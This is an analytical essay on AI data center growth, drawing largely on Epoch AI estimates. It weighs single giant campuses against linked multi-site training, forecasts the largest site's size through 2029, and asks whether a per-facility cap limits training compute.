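A single campus is also easier to permit and staff. The 23 power plants in Epoch's design are spread over nine states, so a developer would have to deal with different regulators, find skilled workers and materials near each plant, and get permission to lay cable across state lines. The cable is cheap, but Epoch expects the permits to be complicated. On a single campus, a developer faces one set of local rules and can move the same crews from one building to the next.

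A large campus also protects its owner against changes in how developers train models. It can run any method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that need constant communication between chips and may work only on a single site. Developers have to decide years ahead whether to build on one site or several. Microsoft began clearing land in Wisconsin in July 2023, and Epoch AI expects the last buildings to open in May 2028. Epoch acknowledges that recent trends in training favour distant sites, but a new technique could reverse those trends before such a campus is finished.

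A developer that plans to link its campuses still has a reason to make each one large. In the DiLoCo experiments, models got worse as the number of separately trained copies rose, so two big sites would be better than eight small ones with the same total number of chips.

### Why power favours several sites

The main argument for splitting training across campuses is that power is easier to find in smaller amounts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past growth continues, a leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW of power. The chips and the money looked obtainable, but no existing industrial facility uses close to 9 GW. John Ketchum, head of the utility company NextEra, said in 2024 that some locations could readily supply 1 GW to a data center but that 5 GW would "take some work".

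Much of the power that will be available soon comes in smaller amounts at separate sites. Power companies build enough plants to meet peak demand, so some plants stand idle for most of the year. The most spare capacity Epoch AI found at one gas plant was about 780 MW, in Maryland. Two plants about a kilometre apart in New Jersey have roughly 900 MW between them. Epoch also cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that the US grid could supply 76 GW to new data centers if they agreed to cut their use for 22 hours a year. That is 0.25% of the time, so little computing time would be lost. To use much of this spare capacity, a developer would have to build in many places.

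Utilities have their own reason to prefer smaller customers. A utility that builds power lines and substations for one huge data center could lose a lot of money if the owner went bankrupt or demand for AI fell. It could more easily find new customers for several smaller connections in different regions.

Some of the other arguments for splitting are weaker at the sizes companies are now planning. Epoch notes that requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, but its own 23-site design would not avoid that wait because every site has at least 300 MW. Transmission lines also limit the size of a site, but the highest-capacity corridors in the US carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, well above the 2.7 GW or so that Fairwater Wisconsin should need at full size, including cooling.

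Developers can also generate their own power. As of its October 2025 article, Epoch knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Goodnight, Google's Texas campus, comes close. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, lists 20 gas turbines there totaling about 933 MW, along with a 265 MW wind farm and batteries. At Epoch's usual ratio, the finished campus would need about 1.2 GW, so the turbines could supply most of it.

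A network of sites can also keep growing after any one campus has run out of land or power. Microsoft designed the AI WAN with this in mind, so it can connect supercomputers of different generations. A company can therefore add a new campus to its older ones instead of building a replacement bigger than all of them.

### At what size would developers start linking?

Epoch AI concludes that companies will try to get as much power as they can at each site and will link sites only when they have to. Its article is inconsistent about when that will happen. The subtitle says developers will probably build multi-gigawatt data centers before they adopt multi-site training. In the text, Epoch AI expects single sites of up to a gigawatt, and linked clusters for anything over 10 GW, with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts at each site. The article doesn't say what companies will do between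 1 and 10 GW, the range that includes all five of the largest planned sites.

Single sites at New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have already passed the lower figure. At least one AI data center builder, Crusoe, is considering a single campus at the upper figure. It has designed a 1.8 GW project in Wyoming so that it could expand to 10 GW.

But linking began much earlier than the article suggests. Google trained Gemini Ultra at several sites in 2023, when no AI campus was close to a gigawatt, and Microsoft announced its Fairwater link in 2025, before either campus had reached that size. Google's stated reasons included a lack of space and power at any one site, which fits Epoch's idea that companies link when they have to. When they have to seems to depend on how much space and power each company can get at its own locations, and how soon, so there may be no single campus size at which companies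 start linking.

### Do companies that link build smaller sites?

If linking campuses made large ones unnecessary, the companies with the most experience of linking should have the smallest sites. The table compares companies' sites using Epoch AI's data from June 2026. It lists the companies roughly in order of how strong the evidence is that they train across campuses. The third column gives the largest site's share of the total computing capacity Epoch had found at sites where the company owns the chips. The planned sizes come from Epoch's more recent projections.

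| Owner | Largest site, mid-2026 (H100-equivalents) | Share of owner's tracked capacity | Largest planned site (MW of IT power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 310,000 | 18% | 1,006 |
| Microsoft | 740,000 | 45% | 2,263 |
| Meta | 760,000 | 51% | 1,632 |
| Amazon (sites for Anthropic) | 820,000 | 68% | 1,925 |
| SpaceX | 1,110,000 | 80% | 1,531 |

The mid-2026 figures fit the idea well. Google had 13 operating sites with a median of 110,000 H100-equivalents, while SpaceX had four-fifths of its capacity at Colossus 2. However, the cause could run the other way. Google already had campuses all over the country for its other services, which gave it a reason to learn how to train across them. SpaceX started with a single site near Memphis and had no other campus to link it to.

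The planned sites don't fit the pattern. Microsoft advertises its network more than any other company does, and it has the largest planned site. It also kept enlarging the Wisconsin campus after announcing the link to Atlanta. According to Epoch AI, by May 2026 Microsoft had replaced its original layout for the second part of the campus with a nine-building one. These nine buildings would add about 1.5 GW to the 737 MW that Epoch expects from the first two.

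Microsoft's plan for giant sites included linking them from the beginning. According to Patel and colleagues, some of the campuses that Microsoft and OpenAI meant to link in 2024 were to be larger than any of Google's.

Google is also moving toward bigger sites. Besides the 2 million H100-equivalents projected for Goodnight, Epoch's June data includes a projection of 1.4 million at Fort Wayne, Indiana, in April 2028. The Fort Wayne figure is more than four times the capacity of Google's largest site in mid-2026.

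Goodnight is weaker evidence about Google's training plans than its size suggests. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (2026) lists the owner and user of the chips as speculative, although Google has announced that it is building a data center in the same county. Epoch also expects the site to have Nvidia chips, whereas Google trained Gemini on its own TPUs. Google might rent much of the campus to cloud customers. The site also did not originate with Google. Cleanview reports that Crusoe applied for tax relief there in August 2024, using building designs from OpenAI's Stargate project.

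The schedule is uncertain too. Between June and July 2026, Epoch pushed back its opening dates for the first two buildings by six months, to December 2026 and February 2027, but left its completion date at October 2027. To meet that date, Google would have to go from 206 MW to 1,006 MW in less than eight months.

If Goodnight opens on time, the power of Google's largest site would, by a rough comparison, have grown more slowly than the industry record. In August 2024, Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held that record, with 237 MW and 80,000 H100-equivalents. By October 2027, the power of Google's largest site would have grown 4.2-fold and the industry record at least sixfold, since Epoch's November ranking projects 1,531 MW for Colossus 2 in 2027. The computing capacity of Google's largest site would have grown 25-fold, doubling about every eight months, which is almost as fast as the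 past industry trend of doubling every seven months.

The two measures differ so much because Papillion's chips did little computing per watt by today's standards. The power figures are better evidence about where companies choose to build, because a utility has to supply the same megawatts however much computing the chips do with them. They suggest that a company with long experience of linking campuses may feel less pressure to find the largest possible power supply. But the evidence covers only one company at two dates, and one of the figures is a projection.

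The estimates for Google's smaller sites are also unsettled. A later Epoch AI estimate gave the company's site at Pryor, Oklahoma, 637,000 H100-equivalents, twice the June figure. Epoch AI's *Google Red Oak* (2026) gives 108,000 for a Texas site, up from 47,000 in June, and its *Google Midlothian* (2026) gives 191,000 for another, up from 56,000. Epoch probably changed its view of which chips these sites use, since Google is unlikely to have expanded so many sites this much at once. Red Oak and Midlothian are still small, at 77 MW and 103 MW, compared with 1,246 MW at Colossus 2.

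Epoch's June data also covered only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch prioritized the largest sites. The table's third column therefore probably overstates the shares for companies with many small sites that Epoch hasn't found.

The comparison covers only five companies, which differ in many ways, so it can't show how large Fairwater Wisconsin would have been if Microsoft had no network. Microsoft might have sought 4 GW there. But the comparison does show that a company with a working link between campuses can still want more than 2 GW at one of them, so linking alone is unlikely to stop the largest site from growing.

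### A developer that turned down a larger site

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI had planned to expand the campus in Abilene, Texas, to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity in other locations. This looks more like substitution. A developer might well do this because it could link its sites easily, or because it had found power elsewhere that was cheaper or available sooner.

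Microsoft took the 900 MW site next to OpenAI's campus at Abilene, so the power there did not go unused. In its June data, Epoch projected that the site would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027. Epoch counts it separately from OpenAI's campus because a different company owns the chips. Together, the two sites would have about 2.5 million, more than Epoch projects for Goodnight.

OpenAI also still plans large campuses, including another in Shackelford County, just across the county line from Abilene. In May, Epoch expected that campus to reach 2 GW and 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. The 2 GW probably includes cooling, because the site is not among Epoch's five largest planned sites by IT power. OpenAI seems to have moved some of its planned growth from one very large campus to others of similar size.

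### How much work needs a giant campus?

Pretraining gains most from a single campus, but the final training of released models takes up a small part of developers' computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' spending on computing for research and development went to these final runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers whose accounts were published when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

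These shares of spending include reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as pretraining, so pretraining's share is smaller still. But experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

Serving users also takes a large share of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development. For Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates $2.7 billion for serving users in 2025, about 40% of the total, and $4.1 billion for research and development.

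If OpenAI still spent about a tenth of its research computing on final training runs in 2025, those runs used only about 5% of its total computing. But a single run can need more than 5% of its chips, because a developer wants to finish in a few months. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and 5% of that is 87,000 running all year. Doing the same amount of computing in a single 100-day run would take about 320,000.

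That is close to the 370,000 at Fairwater Atlanta, which set the single-site record in October 2025. The calculation is crude because it applies a 2024 share to a later, much larger fleet, and because OpenAI trains more than one model a year. Still, it shows how a developer could want one very large site for its biggest run while keeping most of its chips elsewhere.

### Reinforcement learning and distance

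Reinforcement learning reduces the need for a giant campus, because the machines that produce attempts don't have to stay synchronized with the rest. Epoch AI explains that producing an attempt takes more chip time than learning from it, mainly because while producing attempts, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory. The system may also discard groups of attempts that all got the same score, since the model learns nothing from comparing them. It then has to produce more attempts for each update.

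Prime Intellect put this into practice with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines in different places generated attempts, and they used four times as much computing as the machines that trained the model. At that ratio, a 1 GW run would need only about 200 MW in one place, and the other 800 MW could be almost anywhere. Leading developers may have quite different ratios, because they train larger models on longer tasks. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer in 2025 that reinforcement learning was "something we don't understand as well" as pretraining.

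Developers that could distribute reinforcement learning don't always do it. Prime Intellect had already shown that it could work with scattered machines, but it used a centralized cluster for its next and larger project, INTELLECT-3. Meta did both the pretraining and the reinforcement learning for Muse Wonder at Prometheus. A company that already has enough chips in one place gains little by sending part of the work elsewhere.

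### Smaller sites, or sites anywhere?

The shift toward reinforcement learning, experiments and serving users makes location matter less, but doesn't necessarily favour small sites. Work that tolerates distance can run on small sites near spare power or equally well on a giant campus. Even a developer that no longer needs a fast network between all its chips still saves on permits and construction by building in one place.

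Placing many small sites close to users would make responses only slightly faster. Epoch AI estimates that a network as spread out as the one in its 10 GW design would cut the delay by about 25 ms at most. Few users would notice, because AI models often take seconds to begin an answer. A remote campus in Texas can therefore serve customers in New York almost as well as a building in New Jersey can.

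A large campus is also easier to repurpose. Its owner can pretrain a model there, then use the same chips for reinforcement learning, run models for customers on them, or rent them out. SpaceX now rents part of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Small scattered sites can serve most of these purposes too, but they would need much better links to handle a large pretraining run.

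Most AI capacity is already outside the giant campuses. The 99 sites in the latest Epoch AI data have 15.7 GW of IT power, an average of about 160 MW each, and Colossus 2 has 8% of the total. Much of the new capacity for serving users and generating data could be built at sites of ordinary size without slowing the growth of the largest ones.

The changing mix of work could still make very large sites less attractive to utilities. A long training run uses power fairly predictably, while demand from users and research jobs fluctuates much more. On a gigawatt campus, those swings can be large enough to cause trouble for the local grid. Spreading the work over several regions would make each swing smaller. Training also causes rapid swings when many chips start and stop together, and Microsoft has chosen to handle these inside its Fairwater campuses. According to the trade publication Converge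 Digest, Microsoft uses on-site energy storage, limits that make the chips slow themselves down, and extra computing work to fill sudden drops in demand.

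## How large will the largest site be by the end of 2029, and would linking be what slows it?

Published forecasts for the largest single campus in 2030 range from 1 GW to 9 GW. The largest site has so far grown faster than researchers projected in 2025, but the campuses planned for 2028 would bring growth back close to that projection. The size of the largest site in 2029 depends largely on projects that developers have announced but barely started.

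### Forecasts for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and that one developer could use 2 to 45 GW for a training run spread over a network of sites. It based the campus range on Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant and on reports that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a 5 GW campus. Epoch doubted that any power station then planned in the US could supply an adjoining site with more than 3 GW by 2030, because the latest stations of that size had taken about five years to build. A campus could use the grid instead, but all the data centers in Northern Virginia, the country's largest hub, had only 5 GW in total and were on course to reach about 10 GW. Epoch therefore thought a local power supply was unlikely to support more than 10 GW of training.

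Epoch worked out the network figure from national totals. It expected US data centers to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and other uses to take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would get about 8 GW.

The largest campus passed 1 GW in October 2026, more than three years before Epoch's target date. National capacity is also ahead of schedule. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that US AI data centers will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. By the 2024 method, one developer could then use 5 to 8 GW for a training run, while current projections put the largest single site at about 1.8 GW.

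The 9 GW forecast comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which extends past growth to June 2030 for the leading system on one contiguous campus. It projects 600 MW in June 2026, 1 GW in June 2027, 2 GW in June 2028 and 5 GW in June 2029. Colossus 2 had 946 MW in June 2026, over 50% more than projected, and two sites passed 1 GW eight months early. But Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028, would be only slightly ahead of the projection. The largest site's power would then have to double in about a year to keep up. Pilz and his co-authors thought 2 GW in 2028 was feasible but expected permits, equipment shortages and local opposition to make 9 GW in 2030 very hard.

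Some similar-looking forecasts are for training runs or clusters that could span several sites. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expect the largest training run in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW. IFP, a think tank, expects the largest clusters to need about 5 GW by 2030 and to span several data centers. Neither forecast gives the share that would be at one site.

Epoch AI's projections for individual sites, published when it launched its database, have had mixed results. It expected 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in 2026, slightly less than the site now has. It also expected 5 million each at Hyperion and Fairwater Wisconsin, but has since lowered both figures.

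### Campuses of 5 GW or more

Companies have announced or sketched at least four campuses that could reach 5 GW. None of them is close to that size.

| Campus | Announced size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio (OpenAI) | 8 GW of IT power by 2032 | First 800 MW due in 2028; major permits pending |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 5 GW by 2036 | Under construction; Epoch projects 1.6 GW in 2028 |
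| Colossus 3, Arizona (SpaceX) | Up to 6 GW requested | No county approval at the end of November |
| Crusoe's project, Wyoming | 1.8 GW, with room for 10 GW | The larger figure is a design option |

PORTS-Pike would be built on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that the developer SB Energy would build the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI plans to use it for frontier training and for its products. The first 800 MW can mostly use existing power lines, but the rest needs new power plants and transmission.

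The developers have so far sought permission for much less than 8 GW. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that the full plan includes 9.2 GW of gas generation, but that the plant now in permitting is for up to about 2 GW and is due to start in stages from the third quarter of 2028. A high-voltage line of roughly 50 miles also needs state approval. On 18 November, Pike County (2026) published proposed terms for up to 17 buildings. It expected construction to begin in 2026 but had not yet reached a final agreement with SB Energy.

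If PORTS-Pike had 800 MW at the end of 2028 and grew evenly to 8 GW at the end of 2032, it would have 2.6 GW at the end of 2029. The power plans imply a similar figure. The whole project has about 1.25 GW of planned generation per gigawatt of IT power, so a 2 GW plant could support 1.6 GW, for a total of 2.4 GW with the first 800 MW.

Meta announced its 5 GW plan for Hyperion in July (Compton, 2026, *Meta expands Louisiana data center in $50B AI push, boosting rural community*). The $50 billion price is $10 billion per gigawatt, about a quarter of Epoch's usual estimate, so it probably leaves out most of the chips. Meta does not expect to finish until 2036, and the utility Entergy has applied to build another 4.5 GW of generation for the site (李, *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*). If capacity grows steadily from Epoch's figure of 1.6 GW in 2028 to 5 GW in 2036, Hyperion would have 2.0 to 2.4 GW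 at the end of 2029, depending on when in 2028 the current work ends.

### Three scenarios for the end of 2029

The end of 2029 is 38 months after the start of November 2026, so a site that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2<sup>38/*d*</sup>. The table projects three scenarios from two starting points: New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, which led Epoch AI's ranking in early November, and the 1,246 MW that Epoch has since counted at Colossus 2. In the planned-growth scenario, the largest site reaches Fairwater Wisconsin's planned size in 2028, which requires a doubling time of 16 months from the lower figure and 21 months from the higher one.

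| Scenario | From 1,037 MW | From 1,246 MW | Sense of flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten-month doubling continues | 14 GW | 17 GW | The site's own growth doesn't flatten |
| Planned growth continues past 2028 | 5.4 GW | 4.4 GW | The largest site grows more slowly than before |
| No site exceeds Fairwater Wisconsin's planned size | 2.3 GW | 2.3 GW | The largest site stops growing in 2028 |

**If the ten-month doubling continues**, the largest site will reach 14 GW by the end of 2029, but this is very unlikely. Including cooling, the site would need about 17 GW, two and a half times the capacity of Grand Coulee, the largest power plant in the US. At Epoch AI's usual cost per gigawatt, it would cost about $550 billion, more than the $500 billion announced for the whole Stargate project. Its owner would have to add 7 GW in the last ten months, whereas Colossus 2 added about 1 GW in the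 year to October 2026. No announced campus is large enough, and a developer could find this much power far more easily across several sites. Epoch thinks companies should be able to get 10 GW by combining nearby locations.

For growth to continue as planned past 2028, some site would have to exceed Fairwater Wisconsin by 2 to 3 GW within 19 months of Fairwater's completion. PORTS-Pike could do it by opening 10 to 12 of its 17 buildings by the end of 2029, but its planned power supply would support only about half that many. Colossus 3 could do it if SpaceX got approval soon and received most of the power it has requested. SpaceX is aiming for about 13 GW across all its campuses in 2027, and it would need to put a bit more than a third of that at Colossus 3.

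**For Fairwater Wisconsin to be the largest site at its planned size**, Microsoft has to finish the campus and no rival can exceed it. Small delays at PORTS-Pike and Hyperion would keep those two below 2.3 GW. But the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so developers can start others during 2027 and still open them by the end of 2029. SpaceX could also rule this scenario out within weeks if Colossus 2 reaches the roughly 2.5 GW that Musk promised in December.

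The largest site will probably be 2.5 to 5 GW at the end of 2029. That is one or two doublings from Colossus 2's present size, or one every 19 to 38 months. The low end allows for the delays that have affected most big projects, and the high end would require one of the 5 GW campuses to go unusually well. Either way, the largest site would keep growing, but much more slowly than it has since 2024.

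The largest site could still flatten in relative terms if linked networks grow faster. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its total would grow sixfold in two years. The largest single site had 626 MW at the end of 2025 and would roughly triple over the same period. OpenAI's total is only an upper limit on the size of its linked network, because other companies own the sites and much of the capacity serves users. That limit would grow about twice as fast as the largest site.

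### What could slow the largest site

A slowdown in 2028 and 2029 could come from a shortage of power, money or chips, from local opposition, or from linking, and any of these could produce the same growth curve.

A chip shortage is the least likely cause of a slowdown at the largest site. A 5.4 GW site would hold about 16 million H100-equivalents if it matched the 2,900 per megawatt that Epoch projects for Stargate New Mexico. Epoch estimated in 2024 that manufacturers could supply 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for a single developer's training run by 2030. A shortage would also slow small sites and linked networks, so it would not explain why the largest site in particular fell behind.

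Money is a more serious constraint. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Tight credit would affect sites of every size, but it may affect giant campuses built for one tenant first. At PORTS-Pike, Nvidia has agreed to cover up to $105 billion of the owners' losses if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying rent. The owners of a small site would have less need for such a guarantee because they could find another tenant more easily.

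AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. Such opposition could hold back large campuses, but it could also discourage developers from spreading out, since they would have to win over several communities instead of one. A very large project can also offer a community more. For example, Pike County's proposed terms include $1.5 billion in place of property taxes and $300 million in upfront payments.

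Power is the constraint that most clearly depends on a site's size, because developers can find it more easily in smaller amounts. Even at PORTS-Pike, only the first 800 MW can rely mostly on existing lines.

### Linking as a response and as a reason

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* and Transformer both present multi-site training as a way around the difficulty of finding several gigawatts in one place. But linking can also lead a developer to accept a smaller site instead of looking for more power there.

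Suppose a utility offers a developer 1 GW now and a second gigawatt at the same site in two years. If the developer could train on only one campus, it might wait or pay for its own gas turbines. With good fiber, it might instead build the second gigawatt elsewhere and link the two sites, leaving the first at 1 GW. Both the power shortage and the link would then have limited the first site, because it would probably have grown to 2 GW if the utility had offered 2 GW at once or if linking were impossible.

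The more linking costs, the longer a developer will wait for power at one site before splitting its capacity. In Epoch's 10 GW design, the network and the time spent waiting for data add roughly 6% to the cost of the buildings and chips. If the buildings and chips lose their value evenly over five years, 6% of their cost equals between three and four months of use. On this crude estimate, a developer that expected to wait longer than that for more power at its first site would do better to build at a second one. Delays of a few months are common, so cheap linking could keep many sites smaller than they would otherwise be.

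However, this calculation assumes that the developer has a second site ready, needs all its chips for one synchronous run, and can't revisit the choice later. A developer can build at the second site now and still take the extra power at the first when it arrives, so linking would delay the large site's growth without preventing it. Microsoft seems to be doing something like this, since it is still enlarging Fairwater Wisconsin after linking it to Atlanta.

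### Abilene and PORTS-Pike

OpenAI decided in March 2026 not to expand its Abilene campus. This is the closest a developer has come so far to turning down power at a very large site, though Tom's Hardware notes that the parties had never finalized the lease for the expansion. Reuters' sources, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, said 600 MW would move to other Stargate campuses.

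A lack of power does not seem to have stopped the Abilene expansion, because the project that Microsoft took over includes its own power plant (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*). But there are explanations other than linking. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reports that talks had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to concentrate on sites for newer chips. OpenAI does not appear to have said that it would link the replacement capacity to Abilene, and without a link, the decision is weak evidence about multi-campus training.

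Other companies soon wanted the space. Meta considered leasing it before Microsoft stepped in, and the ten buildings on the tract should still reach 2.1 GW. One developer's choice to use smaller sites may therefore do little to limit a location's size while others are competing for its power. That choice does affect the record, because the tract now counts as two sites.

Five months after dropping the Abilene expansion, OpenAI signed for 8 GW at PORTS-Pike, which it would be unlikely to do if it had come to prefer medium-sized linked campuses. The commitment is weaker than it looks because OpenAI pays only for capacity that SB Energy has completed. It is still better evidence of what OpenAI wants than Abilene is, and it suggests that OpenAI would use a much larger site if someone could build one. For now, power and financing explain the expected slowdown better than linking does.

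### Observations that would separate the causes

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A developer turns down affordable power at a training site and adds the same capacity at a campus linked to it | Linking is a reason to accept smaller sites |
| A developer cancels a fully financed expansion and names a linked campus as the replacement | Linking is a reason to accept smaller sites |
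| Developers ask for more power at their largest sites, are refused or delayed, and then link other sites | Power is the limit and linking is the response |
| Developers cut back at large and small sites together | Money is short |
| Finished buildings with working power connections stand empty | Chips are short |
| Local governments reject large campuses but approve smaller ones | Local opposition limits size |

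Comparing developers would also help. SpaceX has most of its computing at one site and has not described a training run across several sites, while Google and Microsoft have working links. If Google's and Microsoft's largest sites levelled off while SpaceX's kept growing, linking would be a plausible cause. If all three levelled off together, a shared limit such as power would be a more likely cause.

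Developers are choosing the size of their 2029 campuses in 2026 and 2027, before anyone has publicly shown a synchronous run on a million H100-equivalents across several sites. If they scaled back their plans only after such a run succeeded, the case that linking was the cause would be much stronger. Satellite images would show that the campuses were smaller but not why. The best evidence of the reason would be utility filings that record how much power a developer requested at each site, how much the utility offered and how much the developer accepted.

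## Is the largest site still the right number to set a cap against?

A government might cap the size of facilities to limit the computing power available to one training run, because bigger runs have tended to produce more capable models. It might also want to limit a developer's total computing power, or the number of places that inspectors have to watch. Linking campuses seriously weakens a facility cap as a limit on single runs. It matters much less for the other two aims, but a facility cap was never well suited to either.

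### What a facility cap can limit

If every training run had to fit on one campus, a cap on campus size would also cap the size of training runs. Once a developer can train across campuses, the size of its largest run depends on how many it can link, which a cap on campus size doesn't limit.

A cap on the size of each site doesn't limit a developer's total compute, even if the sites aren't linked. In Epoch AI's data, Google had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at 14 sites in mid-2026, with 310,000 at the largest. A cap of 500,000 per site would not have affected any of them. Linking only makes compute spread across sites more useful for training.

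A lower cap would give inspectors more sites to visit. The five largest campuses now planned would have 9.1 GW of IT power in total. To hold the same capacity, their owners would need 11 sites under a 1 GW cap and 21 under a 500 MW cap. A treaty that puts inspection first would instead concentrate the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving AI chips into monitored facilities and forbidding all but very small groups of chips anywhere else. This plan would be easier to carry out with a few enormous campuses.

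### Fairwater against Colossus 2

Microsoft's linked Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin are the best test of how far the largest network has outgrown the largest site. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, Atlanta had about 740,000 H100-equivalents and Wisconsin about 450,000, which together slightly exceeded Colossus 2, the largest single site. The table repeats the comparison with later estimates and adds a projection for early 2027.

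| Date | Two Fairwater campuses (H100-equivalents) | Colossus 2 (H100-equivalents) | Fairwater compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 1.19 million | 1.11 million | 7% larger |
| November 2026 | 1.22 million | 1.48 million | 18% smaller |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1.66 million | 1.82 million | 9% smaller |

A regulator that had used Colossus 2 as its baseline would have been close to the figure for Microsoft's pair on all three dates. The 2027 gap may be wider than the table shows, because the Colossus 2 figure for that year comes from Epoch's August projection and Epoch has since raised its power projection for the site.

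The two measures should stay close in 2028, because most of Microsoft's growth is at one campus. Epoch projects that the Wisconsin campus will have 4.53 million H100-equivalents when it is complete. Adding Atlanta's 769,000 brings the pair to 5.3 million, only 17% more than Wisconsin alone. OpenAI's campus in New Mexico, due the same year, should have 5.1 million by itself.

Other networks could be much larger, depending on which links between sites count. If Google's 14 sites counted as one network, that network would have been about 60% larger than Colossus 2 in mid-2026, though Google has not disclosed a training run that used all 14. If each of Google's regional groups counted as a separate network, the largest would have had about 500,000 H100-equivalents, less than half as many as Colossus 2.

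None of these totals is the computing used by a single training run. Epoch lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users of the Fairwater campuses, while Colossus 2 has three users. If the users in each case divided the chips equally, a Fairwater user would have about 610,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026 and a Colossus 2 user about 490,000, which would reverse the order in the table. The real shares are not public.

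Even a developer with a campus to itself will often divide it among many jobs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 runs as large as GPT-4's every month. The site has roughly doubled in size since then. Nobody can tell from a satellite image whether the chips are working on one large model or dozens of smaller ones.

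### How linking multiplies the cap

The total computation in a training run is

*C* = *n* × *S* × *u* × *t*

where *n* is the number of linked sites, *S* is each site's peak speed in operations per second, *u* is the share of that speed that goes into useful training, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. A facility cap limits only *S*.

A cap of 1 million H100-equivalents would limit a site to a peak speed of about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. At a third of that speed, a 100-day training run would perform 5.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations on one site at the cap, or 2.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> on four linked sites, each at the cap.

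In practice, *n* sites give a little less than *n* times the computation of one, because linking lowers *u*. In Epoch's 10 GW design, synchronization adds at most 4.6% to the training time, so 23 sites would do the work of about 22. Low-communication training can lose more. With the 50% penalty that Epoch estimated for eight DiLoCo copies of a small model, eight sites would do the work of about 5.3. In either case, a regulator that assumed one site per run would badly underestimate what a developer with linked sites could train.

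Lowering the cap to compensate would treat developers unequally. Suppose a regulator wanted to limit each training run to 1 million H100-equivalents and expected developers to link four sites. It would have to set the cap at 250,000 per site. SpaceX would then have to shut down or move five-sixths of Colossus 2, while most of Google's sites would already comply.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for numerical limits. The treaty limited both the displacement of each battleship and the total tonnage of each country's battleships, so a navy could not make up for smaller ships by building more of them. A cap only on the size of each AI site would not limit total computing capacity.

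### The case for keeping the site as the baseline

Large sites are easy to find, and a government could identify the largest ones without any company's cooperation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably detect AI facilities above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 1 GW campus is a hundred times that size and can also be traced through its owner's permits and utility filings.

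Finding a site is easier than measuring its computing capacity. On 6 November 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, mainly because it had changed its view of which chips were there. Its estimate of the site's power fell by only 1%. Estimates can also change quickly for good reasons, as when Epoch's figure for Stargate Abilene doubled in four days at the end of October because of one revision and one new stage of construction. A legal baseline would need a fixed date, and it should use either IT power or chip counts that inspectors had checked.

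The argument that large sites hold most of the world's AI capacity is less convincing. The five largest have 4.4 GW of IT power, or 28% of the 15.7 GW at the sites Epoch tracks. Since Epoch tracks a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity, the five probably hold about an eighth of the total. The argument is stronger for some companies, such as SpaceX, which had 80% of its tracked capacity at its largest site in mid-2026. Google had less than a fifth.

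The strongest reason to keep the largest site as the baseline for a cap is that no known frontier run has been too big for the largest campus of its time. Meta trained Muse Wonder at one location. Google spread its Gemini runs over several data centers, but those runs would probably have fit on the largest site any company had at the time.

The largest site may soon be too small a baseline for the largest training run. When it launched its database in late 2025, Epoch projected that the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. In late 2027, Google's Goodnight and SpaceX's Colossus 2 should each have about 2 million. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million, which would be enough, but not until around the start of 2028. If training runs grow as projected, some developers will have to link campuses to keep up.

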